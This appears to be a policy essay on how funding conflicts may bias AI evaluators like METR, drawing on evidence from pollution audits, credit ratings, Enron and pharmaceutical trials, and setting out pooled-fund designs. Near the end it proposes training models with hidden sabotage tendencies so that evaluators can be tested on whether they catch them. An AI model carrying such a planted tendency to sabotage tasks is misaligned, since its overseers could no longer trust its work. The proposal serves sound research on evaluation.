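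Philanthropic funding could soon become more concentrated, or at least more closely tied to one company. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matches employees' share donations, with about half of its staff taking part. It also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if shareholders approve. Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares in total will go to the public good, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*.

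At a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion, 20% of Anthropic would be worth $300–400 billion. If donors gave away 1% of that each year, they would give $3–4 billion. Six large grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion to all their causes in 2025, according to Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, an article hostile to the movement. Evaluators would receive only a small part of the new money, but even 1% of it would be $30–40 million a year.

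METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees would keep out most direct donations. But Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that the newly rich will give through a few established organisations such as Coefficient and Longview. If an Anthropic employee gives $1 million to a Longview fund and Longview's staff then choose METR, the gift may comply with METR's rule because the employee did not direct the money there, even though it came from Anthropic shares. To close this gap, METR would have to ask each fund how much of its money comes from people at the companies METR assesses.

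### Donors who fund both tests and campaigns

Shared funding is also a problem when the same donor supports both evaluators and groups that lobby for evaluation. Leicht argues that these groups are in effect campaigning for the future income of the evaluators their donor funds. A law requiring AI companies to have their models tested would give evaluators more work and influence, and opponents could present the whole effort as one donor's project. Ralston's donations to both METR and AVERI are a small example, since AVERI promotes the kind of outside scrutiny that METR provides.

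Leicht expected sceptics of regulation to draw attention to such links, and they have. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. Her research is evidence of who funds the groups, but it doesn't show that people would trust AI without them. An evaluator's test results also aren't wrong just because its donor funds lobbying.

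Journalism is part of the same dispute. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places in major newsrooms. Its fellowship's funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports METR, so one donor can help pay for both an alarming evaluation and a reporter who covers it. Tarbell denies that donors control its journalism. Transformer, a Tarbell publication funded mainly by Coefficient, also claims editorial independence in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Readers have to judge these assurances by the coverage, as they judge METR by its reports.

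Leicht argues that these links reduce support, based partly on the example of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, helped draft the bill while he was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Critics could therefore claim that he stood to profit from it. Hendrycks later gave up his stake, but Leicht thinks the episode had already reduced political support for the bill.

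Leicht proposes separating evaluation from advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary companies with less of a mission, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire and direct them. This would answer the accusation that donors fund evaluation and advocacy as parts of one campaign. But for-profit evaluators would want repeat business, and if AI companies remained their main customers, they would have the incentive for leniency described earlier. Leicht also credits philanthropists with having paid for tests of distant dangers that the market would not cover. An easier first step would be for evaluators to stay out of campaigns for laws that would require their own services, and for donors to disclose when they fund both evaluators and such campaigns.

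### Limiting a donor's influence

Having many donors can protect an evaluator, but only if the donors are independent of one another. If ten donors each provide 10% of its income and four of them made their money from Anthropic shares, a fall in Anthropic's value could affect 40% of that income at once. Donors can also share convictions. Ten donors who all fear the same catastrophe give an evaluator more financial security than one does, but no more encouragement to report that the danger is small. Donors such as Pew therefore do more for METR's independence than another fund that shares the existing funds' views would.

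An evaluator can cope better with losing a donor if it caps the share of its income that any one donor provides. Suppose an evaluator raises and spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in reserve. If a donor who gives half its income leaves, the reserve lasts one year. If no donor may give more than 20%, the reserve lasts at least two and a half years after one leaves. But a strict cap can force an evaluator to refuse money it can't replace. Epoch would have needed about $91 million from other funders to keep Coefficient's $22.7 million grant to 20% of its funding. A small evaluator could adopt a looser cap and tighten it as it finds more donors.

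Unrestricted grants that last several years address two of the routes. The donor cannot choose the next subject, and the evaluator can publish several reports before it has to ask for more money. Donations to METR through every.org arrive as batched, unrestricted grants, so those donors cannot reserve their money for a particular test. But foundations often want to pay for specific projects, and the pressure returns as a grant nears its end. A donor could reduce this pressure by deciding on renewal a year early, before the last reports appear.

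Selling the shares is the only one of these remedies that removes a financial stake, though it wouldn't change the donor's convictions. A foundation can't always sell shares in a private company quickly, but Anthropic's listing would give Moskovitz's foundation an opportunity to do so. The shares have grown enormously in value, and if the price kept rising after the sale, the foundation would have less to spend on its other causes than if it had kept them. Coefficient Giving already prohibits its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, which prevents them from profiting personally, but the rule doesn't apply to the shares that Good Ventures or Moskovitz's other charitable vehicles own.

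Publishing fuller donor lists would be easier than any of this, and Epoch has shown that it is possible. Epoch publishes the date and amount of each donation it lists, so anyone can see how much it relies on Coefficient. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding and access to unreleased models among the kinds of information that METR sorts by sensitivity. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, such as avoiding harassment. METR could still publish the percentage of its funding that each of its five largest donors provides, name any donor above 10%, and state whether that donor owns shares in a company METR assesses.

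## What other industries show about payers and findings

Most arguments about who should fund AI evaluators rest on reasoning about incentives and on single cases. Researchers studying other industries have measured whether payment changes findings, because they could compare hundreds of reports and check many of them against a second measurement or a later outcome. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

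### What Gujarat's auditors usually reported

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards much like the ones people now propose for AI evaluators. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

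Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

The researchers checked the reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors reported 7% of readings for dust in chimney gases as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all the pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors wrongly reported another 29% as within them.

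The auditors' dust readings clustered just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. This difference is evidence that the auditors made numbers up, because if factories had cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or the government had set the limit to suit them, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

### What happened when the rules changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

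- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not pick another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

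The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. It did not end them, as the dust readings show:

| Share of dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the reformed system. The same firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them, so the improvement didn't come from differences in honesty between firms. This is a reason to doubt that an AI evaluator's good character alone can make up for a bad arrangement.

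About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because factories cut pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model may likewise change little if the company can release the model anyway.

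The result for pollution is less certain than the result for reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the usual system, and the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. About 30% of factories filed no audit in a typical year, although adjusting for this didn't change the main findings about the auditors. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they checked.

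### Why the trial can't show which change worked

Every factory in the reformed system got all the changes at once, and there were too few factories to test each change separately. In the earlier illustration of when leniency is profitable, random assignment means that leniency no longer raises the chance of renewal, while surprise checks raise the chance of exposure. Either change could explain much of the result.

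The parts also depend on one another. A reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work if a central pool had paid them but factories had chosen them. If the researchers had assigned auditors without checking their work, an auditor could have taken a bribe or collected the fee without doing the measurements.

The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, and something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check also reported more accurately at factories under the usual system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the more accurate reporting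 at the reformed factories, because a firm working under both systems could have spent the extra income on better work in both.

Advocates of a pooled fund for AI evaluators can therefore cite the Gujarat trial only as evidence for a package that includes independent assignment and checks. The trial doesn't show that a pooled fund alone would have been enough. It also didn't test financing the pool by charging the factories, since the researchers had raised the money themselves.

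### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared after S&P switched. A general change in the economy cannot easily explain this, because Moody's rated the same bonds.

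Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category. This is small, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category, but it still lowered issuers' interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were the cause.

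But a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), Bonsall found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer should improve the agency's access to non-public information. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it had too little information about issuers.

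This disagreement matters for AI because companies might also share more with an evaluator they pay. But METR has received deep access to Anthropic without a fee, so AI evaluators may be able to get the benefit Bonsall describes without the conflict of interest.

Other studies of corporate bonds also found less fault with the issuer-pays model than its critics might expect. In 2003 Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison of the Federal Reserve studied about 2,000 rating changes. If agencies delayed downgrades to please important clients, bond prices should have fallen well before those downgrades. Covitz and Harrison found no sign that conflicts of interest had an important influence, and concluded that agencies mainly protected their reputations. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P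 was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate, so differences between agencies can evidently matter as much as who pays them.

An agency's owners can also influence its ratings. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied Moody's after it listed on the stock market in 2000. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, owned about 23.5% of it in total. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to bonds from companies in which the two also held important stakes. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. This is fairly direct evidence for the earlier worry about investors who own parts of both an AI evaluator and an AI company, although the S&P ratings used as a benchmark could also be wrong.

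### The credit-rating failures of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities built from American mortgages. The banks that assembled these securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. When house prices fell, the agencies cut many of these ratings sharply. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis.

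Treasury & Risk (2011) reported on research that compared ratings across kinds of borrower, using about 30 years of Moody's data. An A rating should mean roughly the same risk for any borrower, but it didn't:

| Borrower or security with an A rating | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|
| Governments of countries | 0% |
| Companies | 1.8% |
| Securities backed by mortgages and other loans | 27.2% |

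Countries and cities paid about half as much for their ratings as issuers of less creditworthy debt. This fits the idea that agencies rated better-paying clients more leniently, but fees weren't the only difference. Mortgage securities were newer and more complex, and a single fall in house prices could ruin thousands of them together. The agencies could have made the same mistakes in good faith, using bad models.

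Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the staff who monitored complex debt securities after issue judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that had rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia found that the ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Both studies support separating the staff who judge results from the staff who sell, as suggested earlier for Accenture.

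### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In early 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

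Andersen had an enormous reputation to lose, yet a jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed. Andersen's reputation may have offered so little protection partly because the partners in charge of the Enron account gained personally from keeping the client, while the damage from exposure would fall on the whole firm. Accenture's size may therefore be less reassuring than it looks if its team at Anthropic depends on Anthropic for success.

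Koivula and Tlaie conclude from Enron that "financial dependence undermines oversight". The case illustrates how this can happen but doesn't prove that consulting fees caused the failure. Other large audit firms also sold consulting, mostly to clients that didn't collapse. Nobody knows what Andersen would have done if it had earned only the audit fee, which at $25 million was already a strong reason to keep Enron happy. A 2002 study by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail.

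### Industry money in medical research

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on funding and findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with those with other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

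| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies compared with others (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times as often (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 would mean that if 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Cochrane could conclude very little about whether industry sponsorship changes what studies report about side effects, because only four papers covered this and their results were too imprecise.

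The usual measures of study quality don't explain the difference. The industry-sponsored studies were about as good as the others in most respects, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said in a statement from the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". A reader could therefore carefully check an industry-funded trial, find no flaws, and still be looking at a biased selection of evidence.

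Companies can create this bias by choosing the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate and still avoid comparing the drug with a competitor's better one. An AI company that chooses which tests an evaluator runs could benefit similarly without influencing any scores.

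The Cochrane papers compared existing studies, whose sponsors had not been assigned at random. Companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that look likely to work, which would raise their share of favourable results without any bias. But this wouldn't easily explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed less often with their own results. Readers of AI evaluations can check for the same mismatch by comparing a system card's summary with the detailed results, if the company publishes them.

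The size of the effect varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies in surgery found a link between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes, though only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes what looks like a much stronger link in research on drinks. None of 16 intervention studies (such as human trials) funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of 19 with mixed or no industry funding. With so much variation, nobody can apply a ratio from medicine to AI.

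### When disclosure made advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest response to a conflict of interest, and METR relies on it for conflicts it can't remove. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which disclosure did harm. Volunteers saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and estimated how much money was in them, with suggestions from advisers who had looked more closely.

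In one experiment, advisers helped volunteers make estimates. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the volunteers knew about this incentive. These volunteers discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their estimates were worse than those of volunteers who didn't know about the conflict.

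Advisers may have exaggerated to compensate because they expected people to discount their advice, or felt freer to exaggerate because they had given a warning. The same three researchers found a similar effect in 2011 when people estimated house prices. But disclosure can also help. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid one if they had to disclose it.

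The advisers in the coin experiment were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, while METR's reports carry its name and other experts read them closely. Disclosure is therefore less likely to make METR exaggerate. METR's readers probably do face the same problem as those the advisers advised, since its general disclosure of social ties doesn't tell them how far to adjust its conclusions. Disclosure works better if it comes with something the reader can use, such as a second opinion or the underlying evidence.

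### Governments and philanthropists as payers

There is far less evidence on payers outside industry. Cochrane put all non-industry sponsors into one comparison group, so its review can't show whether governments or charities influence the research they fund. If they do, the comparison group isn't a neutral baseline.

Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare how two public bodies judge the same institution. In 2014 Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The difference seemed to come partly from state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and the researchers found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. This suggests that a government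 can be lenient because it wants an industry to do well, even if no official gains personally. The finding is consistent with the worry that AI institutes may be lenient when they sit inside ministries that promote the AI industry.

The Gujarat case also suggests that public inspectors don't necessarily do better. The state's High Court introduced private audits because the government's own inspections seemed to have failed.

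The closest evidence here on philanthropists is indirect. It comes from an experiment on investor-paid credit ratings, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Participants' ratings leaned towards whatever suited the client's financial position, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The experiment mainly shows that taking payment away from the company under review can replace one bias with another. A donor who holds Anthropic shares, or wants evidence that AI is dangerous, also has an interest in the result. But a donor rarely commissions a particular finding as an investor might, so the effect could be much weaker.

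### How far these results carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of interchangeable audit firms, whereas AI has a handful of major companies, and SecureBio's biologists can't replace Apollo Research's specialists in deception. If only two evaluators can do a particular test, random assignment gives each of them the job half the time, and both still have reason to stay on good terms with the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies better than a new evaluator for every model. They also think auditors in a market with few firms may guard their reputations more carefully, but note that this hasn't been enough in American finance.

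The AI companies also have more control than Gujarat's factories had, and changing only who pays would not reduce their power over tests, access and publication. The size of the Gujarat effect is a poor guide to what would happen in AI, because many auditors there seem to have skipped measurements altogether, and there is no sign that the leading AI evaluators do this.

Bias is also hard to detect in a small number of evaluations. Suppose researchers randomly assigned AI evaluations to paid and unpaid evaluators. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Gujarat (29% false passes compared with 5%), they would need about 40 evaluations in each group, and for a difference like the one in medical research (64% favourable results compared with 50%), about 200. METR lists only 22 assessments since March 2023. Payment could therefore bias AI evaluations as much as it seems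 to bias medical research without anyone being able to show it from the published record. Comparing existing reports is a poor substitute for such a trial, because evaluators with different funding usually examine different questions and have different access.

The hardest problem is deciding which findings are wrong. Gujarat's engineers could compare a reading with a legal limit, and investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults. If an evaluator concludes that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, the absence of a catastrophe hardly proves the conclusion right. Evaluators can still check narrower findings, in one respect more easily than in Gujarat, because a company can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested and let a second team repeat the work, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

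Researchers could also plant flaws for evaluators to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, researchers could train several versions of a model, give some of them a hidden tendency to sabotage certain tasks, and hand them to paid and unpaid evaluators with the same time and access. The researchers would know which versions were flawed, and could produce enough of them that the small number of AI companies would not limit the sample. The evaluators would have to believe that their report might affect a real release and a real contract, since evaluators who know they are being tested have little reason to be lenient.

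## Separating who pays from who chooses the evaluator

The Gujarat reform kept the auditing requirement but stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. Several proposals would do something similar for AI. Companies would still pay for evaluations, usually through a pooled fund that collects money from many companies and pays evaluators through a body those companies do not control.

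Brundage and colleagues mention other possible payers, such as insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But they find too little evidence on any of these arrangements to recommend one.

### One evaluation, from the fee to the final check

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues, gives the most detailed design. Kalkar and one co-author, Rumman Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence, which could earn money from such a fund. To see how the design would work, suppose an AI company is about to release a model and the law requires an outside test of the model's hacking abilities.

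The law would make the company pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on the expected evaluation workload, including how many model families the company has and how often it changes them substantially. The company could therefore no longer punish an evaluator by withholding payment. It could still lobby for lower fees, and if each substantial change costs extra, it would have a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

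The money would go to a fund administrator within the organisation that licenses evaluators. The administrator would have its own governance, with no role for AI companies or evaluators. It would not receive the findings, so it could not reward conclusions it liked. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees. This creates a new opening for political influence, because a government that wanted fewer tests could approve less money.

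Next, evaluators submit bids, each with a test plan that names the model version, the question, the methods and the evidence the evaluator needs. The administrator compares prices only among bids that are good enough on skill, security and staffing, which makes it harder to win with a cheap and careless test. Recording the plan in advance also stops the evaluator from quietly dropping a test that turns out badly for the company. But companies may give technical advice on what the administrator asks bidders to do, and they could use that advice to steer the tests away from their weak points.

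A committee then picks the evaluator. Its members serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts and recuse themselves where necessary. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The company can object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Pleasing the company no longer helps an evaluator win its next job, which removes the main reward for leniency. But the evaluator may try to please the committee instead, and a company could wear down a strict evaluator with objections that each take weeks to answer.

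The company may withhold information during the test. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration authority settle such disputes with a binding decision, and let the evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a finding so that a company can't pass by keeping secrets. But arbitration takes time, and the company might release the model in the meantime unless the law makes it wait.

The administrator pays the evaluator in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits its report. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. But if the model does something the plan did not anticipate, the evaluator needs approval for a larger budget before it can investigate at the fund's expense, so it still has some reason to skip the extra work. A small allowance that evaluators could spend without approval would help.

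After the report, the licensing body reviews some evaluations chosen at random and others chosen because the stakes were high or there were credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lack support must redo the work at its own expense, and one that keeps failing can lose its licence. A protected reserve funds repeat tests by other teams, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto. These checks raise the chance of exposing a lenient report. But a reviewer might confirm that an evaluator followed its plan without noticing that the plan was poor.

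The design would change least for the public, who would still have to trust evidence they couldn't see, as they do with METR's report on research speed at Anthropic. The full report would go to the company, the licensing body and, if the company had to correct something, the relevant regulator or court. Businesses that use the model would see the findings relevant to them. The public would get only a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The company could dispute a finding but not suppress it.

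### Five working precedents

Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of their design from existing bodies, which divide the powers quite differently:

| Arrangement | Who sets the fee | Who picks the reviewer | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors | The PCAOB proposes it and the SEC approves it each year | Companies pick their auditors; the PCAOB picks which audits to inspect | The SEC or Congress |
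| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The reviewer and whoever hires it agree a price | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), or the firm with the FCA's approval | Not the firm, once the FCA has ordered a review |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | Its funders decide how much to give | Its own committees | The US Environmental Protection Agency or the motor industry, each for its own share |
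| Drug review fees paid to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with the industry | The FDA, from its own staff | Congress, which must renew the fees every five years |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms | Meta | The board and its trustees; Meta helped choose the first members | Meta, when the trust needs more money |

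The PCAOB is a good precedent for the compulsory fee. The SEC (2026) approved a fee of $306 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest. This money pays for overseeing auditors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB is not a precedent for assigning evaluators.

In Britain, the regulated firm pays for a skilled person's review and may even hire the reviewer, but the FCA has the important powers of deciding whether a review is necessary and what it should cover. This is probably the easiest arrangement to copy for AI, since it needs no fund. Its weakness is that the reviewers include large accounting firms, which may hope to sell other services to the firms they review.

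The Health Effects Institute gets roughly half its money from a regulator and half from the carmakers that the regulator oversees. One committee selects and oversees the research, and a separate one reviews the results. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two American studies that linked fine-particle air pollution to earlier deaths. The institute arranged a reanalysis, which largely confirmed the findings in 2000, although carmakers would presumably have preferred a different answer. Funders with opposite interests can protect a reviewer because neither can easily complain that the other bought the result. A fund for AI evaluations that only AI companies paid into would lack this protection.

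Meta gave its Oversight Board's trust $130 million for the first six years, or about $22 million a year, and cannot take the money back. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one, so Meta can't dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision. But Meta still decides whether to add money, as it did in May 2026, so the board depends on its funder much as a charity does near the end of a generous grant.

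### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Drug companies have paid for FDA reviews since 1992. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't choose its reviewers. In exchange, however, the industry got deadlines, and the FDA now tries to decide on most applications within a fixed number of months.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drug approvals had bunched up in the last weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Still, the result suggests that reviewers under time pressure missed some safety problems.

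Faster reviews also have benefits. In another 2008 study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker approvals under the fee laws had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. They studied the laws as a whole, so both studies could be right.

An AI fund would face the same pressure. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release a new model about every two months, which leaves little time for bids and objections. The companies would probably ask for deadlines in return for their fees. A sensible rule would let an evaluator that runs out of time report which tests it had not finished. The longer assignments that Duflo and colleagues suggested would also avoid a round of bids for every release.

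### An illustration: a levy for 40 evaluations a year

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of model use in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident at $400,000 in tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. That figure is a rough starting point, and the other figures here are invented.

Suppose an evaluation takes six people two months and uses the same amount of tokens. At $500,000 per person per year, including overheads, the staff cost $500,000 and the whole evaluation $900,000. The fund pays for 40 evaluations a year and divides its money among the five accounts that Kalkar and colleagues propose:

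| Account | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| 40 evaluations | $36.0 million |
| Reserve, enough to repeat eight of them | $7.2 million |
| New methods, training and grants to new evaluators | $4.0 million |
| Public reporting | $0.8 million |
| Administration and oversight | $2.0 million |
| Total | $50.0 million |

Four companies share the cost. The fund could charge them in proportion to their revenue, or it could charge a flat $1.25 million for each evaluation:

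| Company | Revenue from AI | Evaluations | Share by revenue | Cost at a flat price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 12 | $30 million | $15 million |
| B | $30 billion | 12 | $15 million | $15 million |
| C | $8 billion | 10 | $4 million | $12.5 million |
| D | $2 billion | 6 | $1 million | $7.5 million |

Under a levy based on revenue, every company would pay 0.05% of its revenue. At a flat price, D would pay 0.375% and A only 0.025%, and D could save money by avoiding evaluations. The levy removes that incentive, but A would pay $15 million towards tests of its rivals' models and might demand a say in how the fund spends it.

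Revenue is also an awkward basis for a levy on a company like Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. A levy on all its revenue would mostly tax advertising, and a levy on AI revenue alone would encourage it to book AI income elsewhere.

The sum is only one-seventh of the $350 million that the PCAOB plans to spend in 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Finding the right specialists would probably be harder than raising the money. The evaluations and repeats would need 48 full-time people a year, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work on dedicated safety evaluation of advanced AI.

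### A fund that companies could leave

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that could start without a new law. Their inspiration is TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding companies and provide the initial funding. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie put at roughly $10–50 million in 2025.

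An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Companies would therefore no longer choose their own assessors, much as under a compulsory fund.

The contributions would be much larger than the companies' previous ones. The Forum's first safety fund raised a little over $10 million in total, some of it from philanthropists, according to Gizmodo's *Google, Microsoft Offer Measly $10 Million to Protect the World from AI* (2023). Koivula and Tlaie are asking each large company for at least that much.

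The main objection is that companies still influence a fund they can stop paying into. If company A left the fund in the illustration, $20 million would remain, enough for 16 evaluations instead of 40. Even without a threat from A, the fund's staff could work this out and might hesitate to assign it an evaluator known for harsh reports.

The boiler owners also had a stronger reason to keep paying than AI companies do, since an exploding boiler would wreck their own premises. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company.

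Companies could reduce the problem by irrevocably committing several years of funding, as Meta did. If they all paid five years' contributions upfront, a company angered by a report could not withhold the next year's money. The pressure would return as the money ran low, so the companies would have to agree on renewal well before then.

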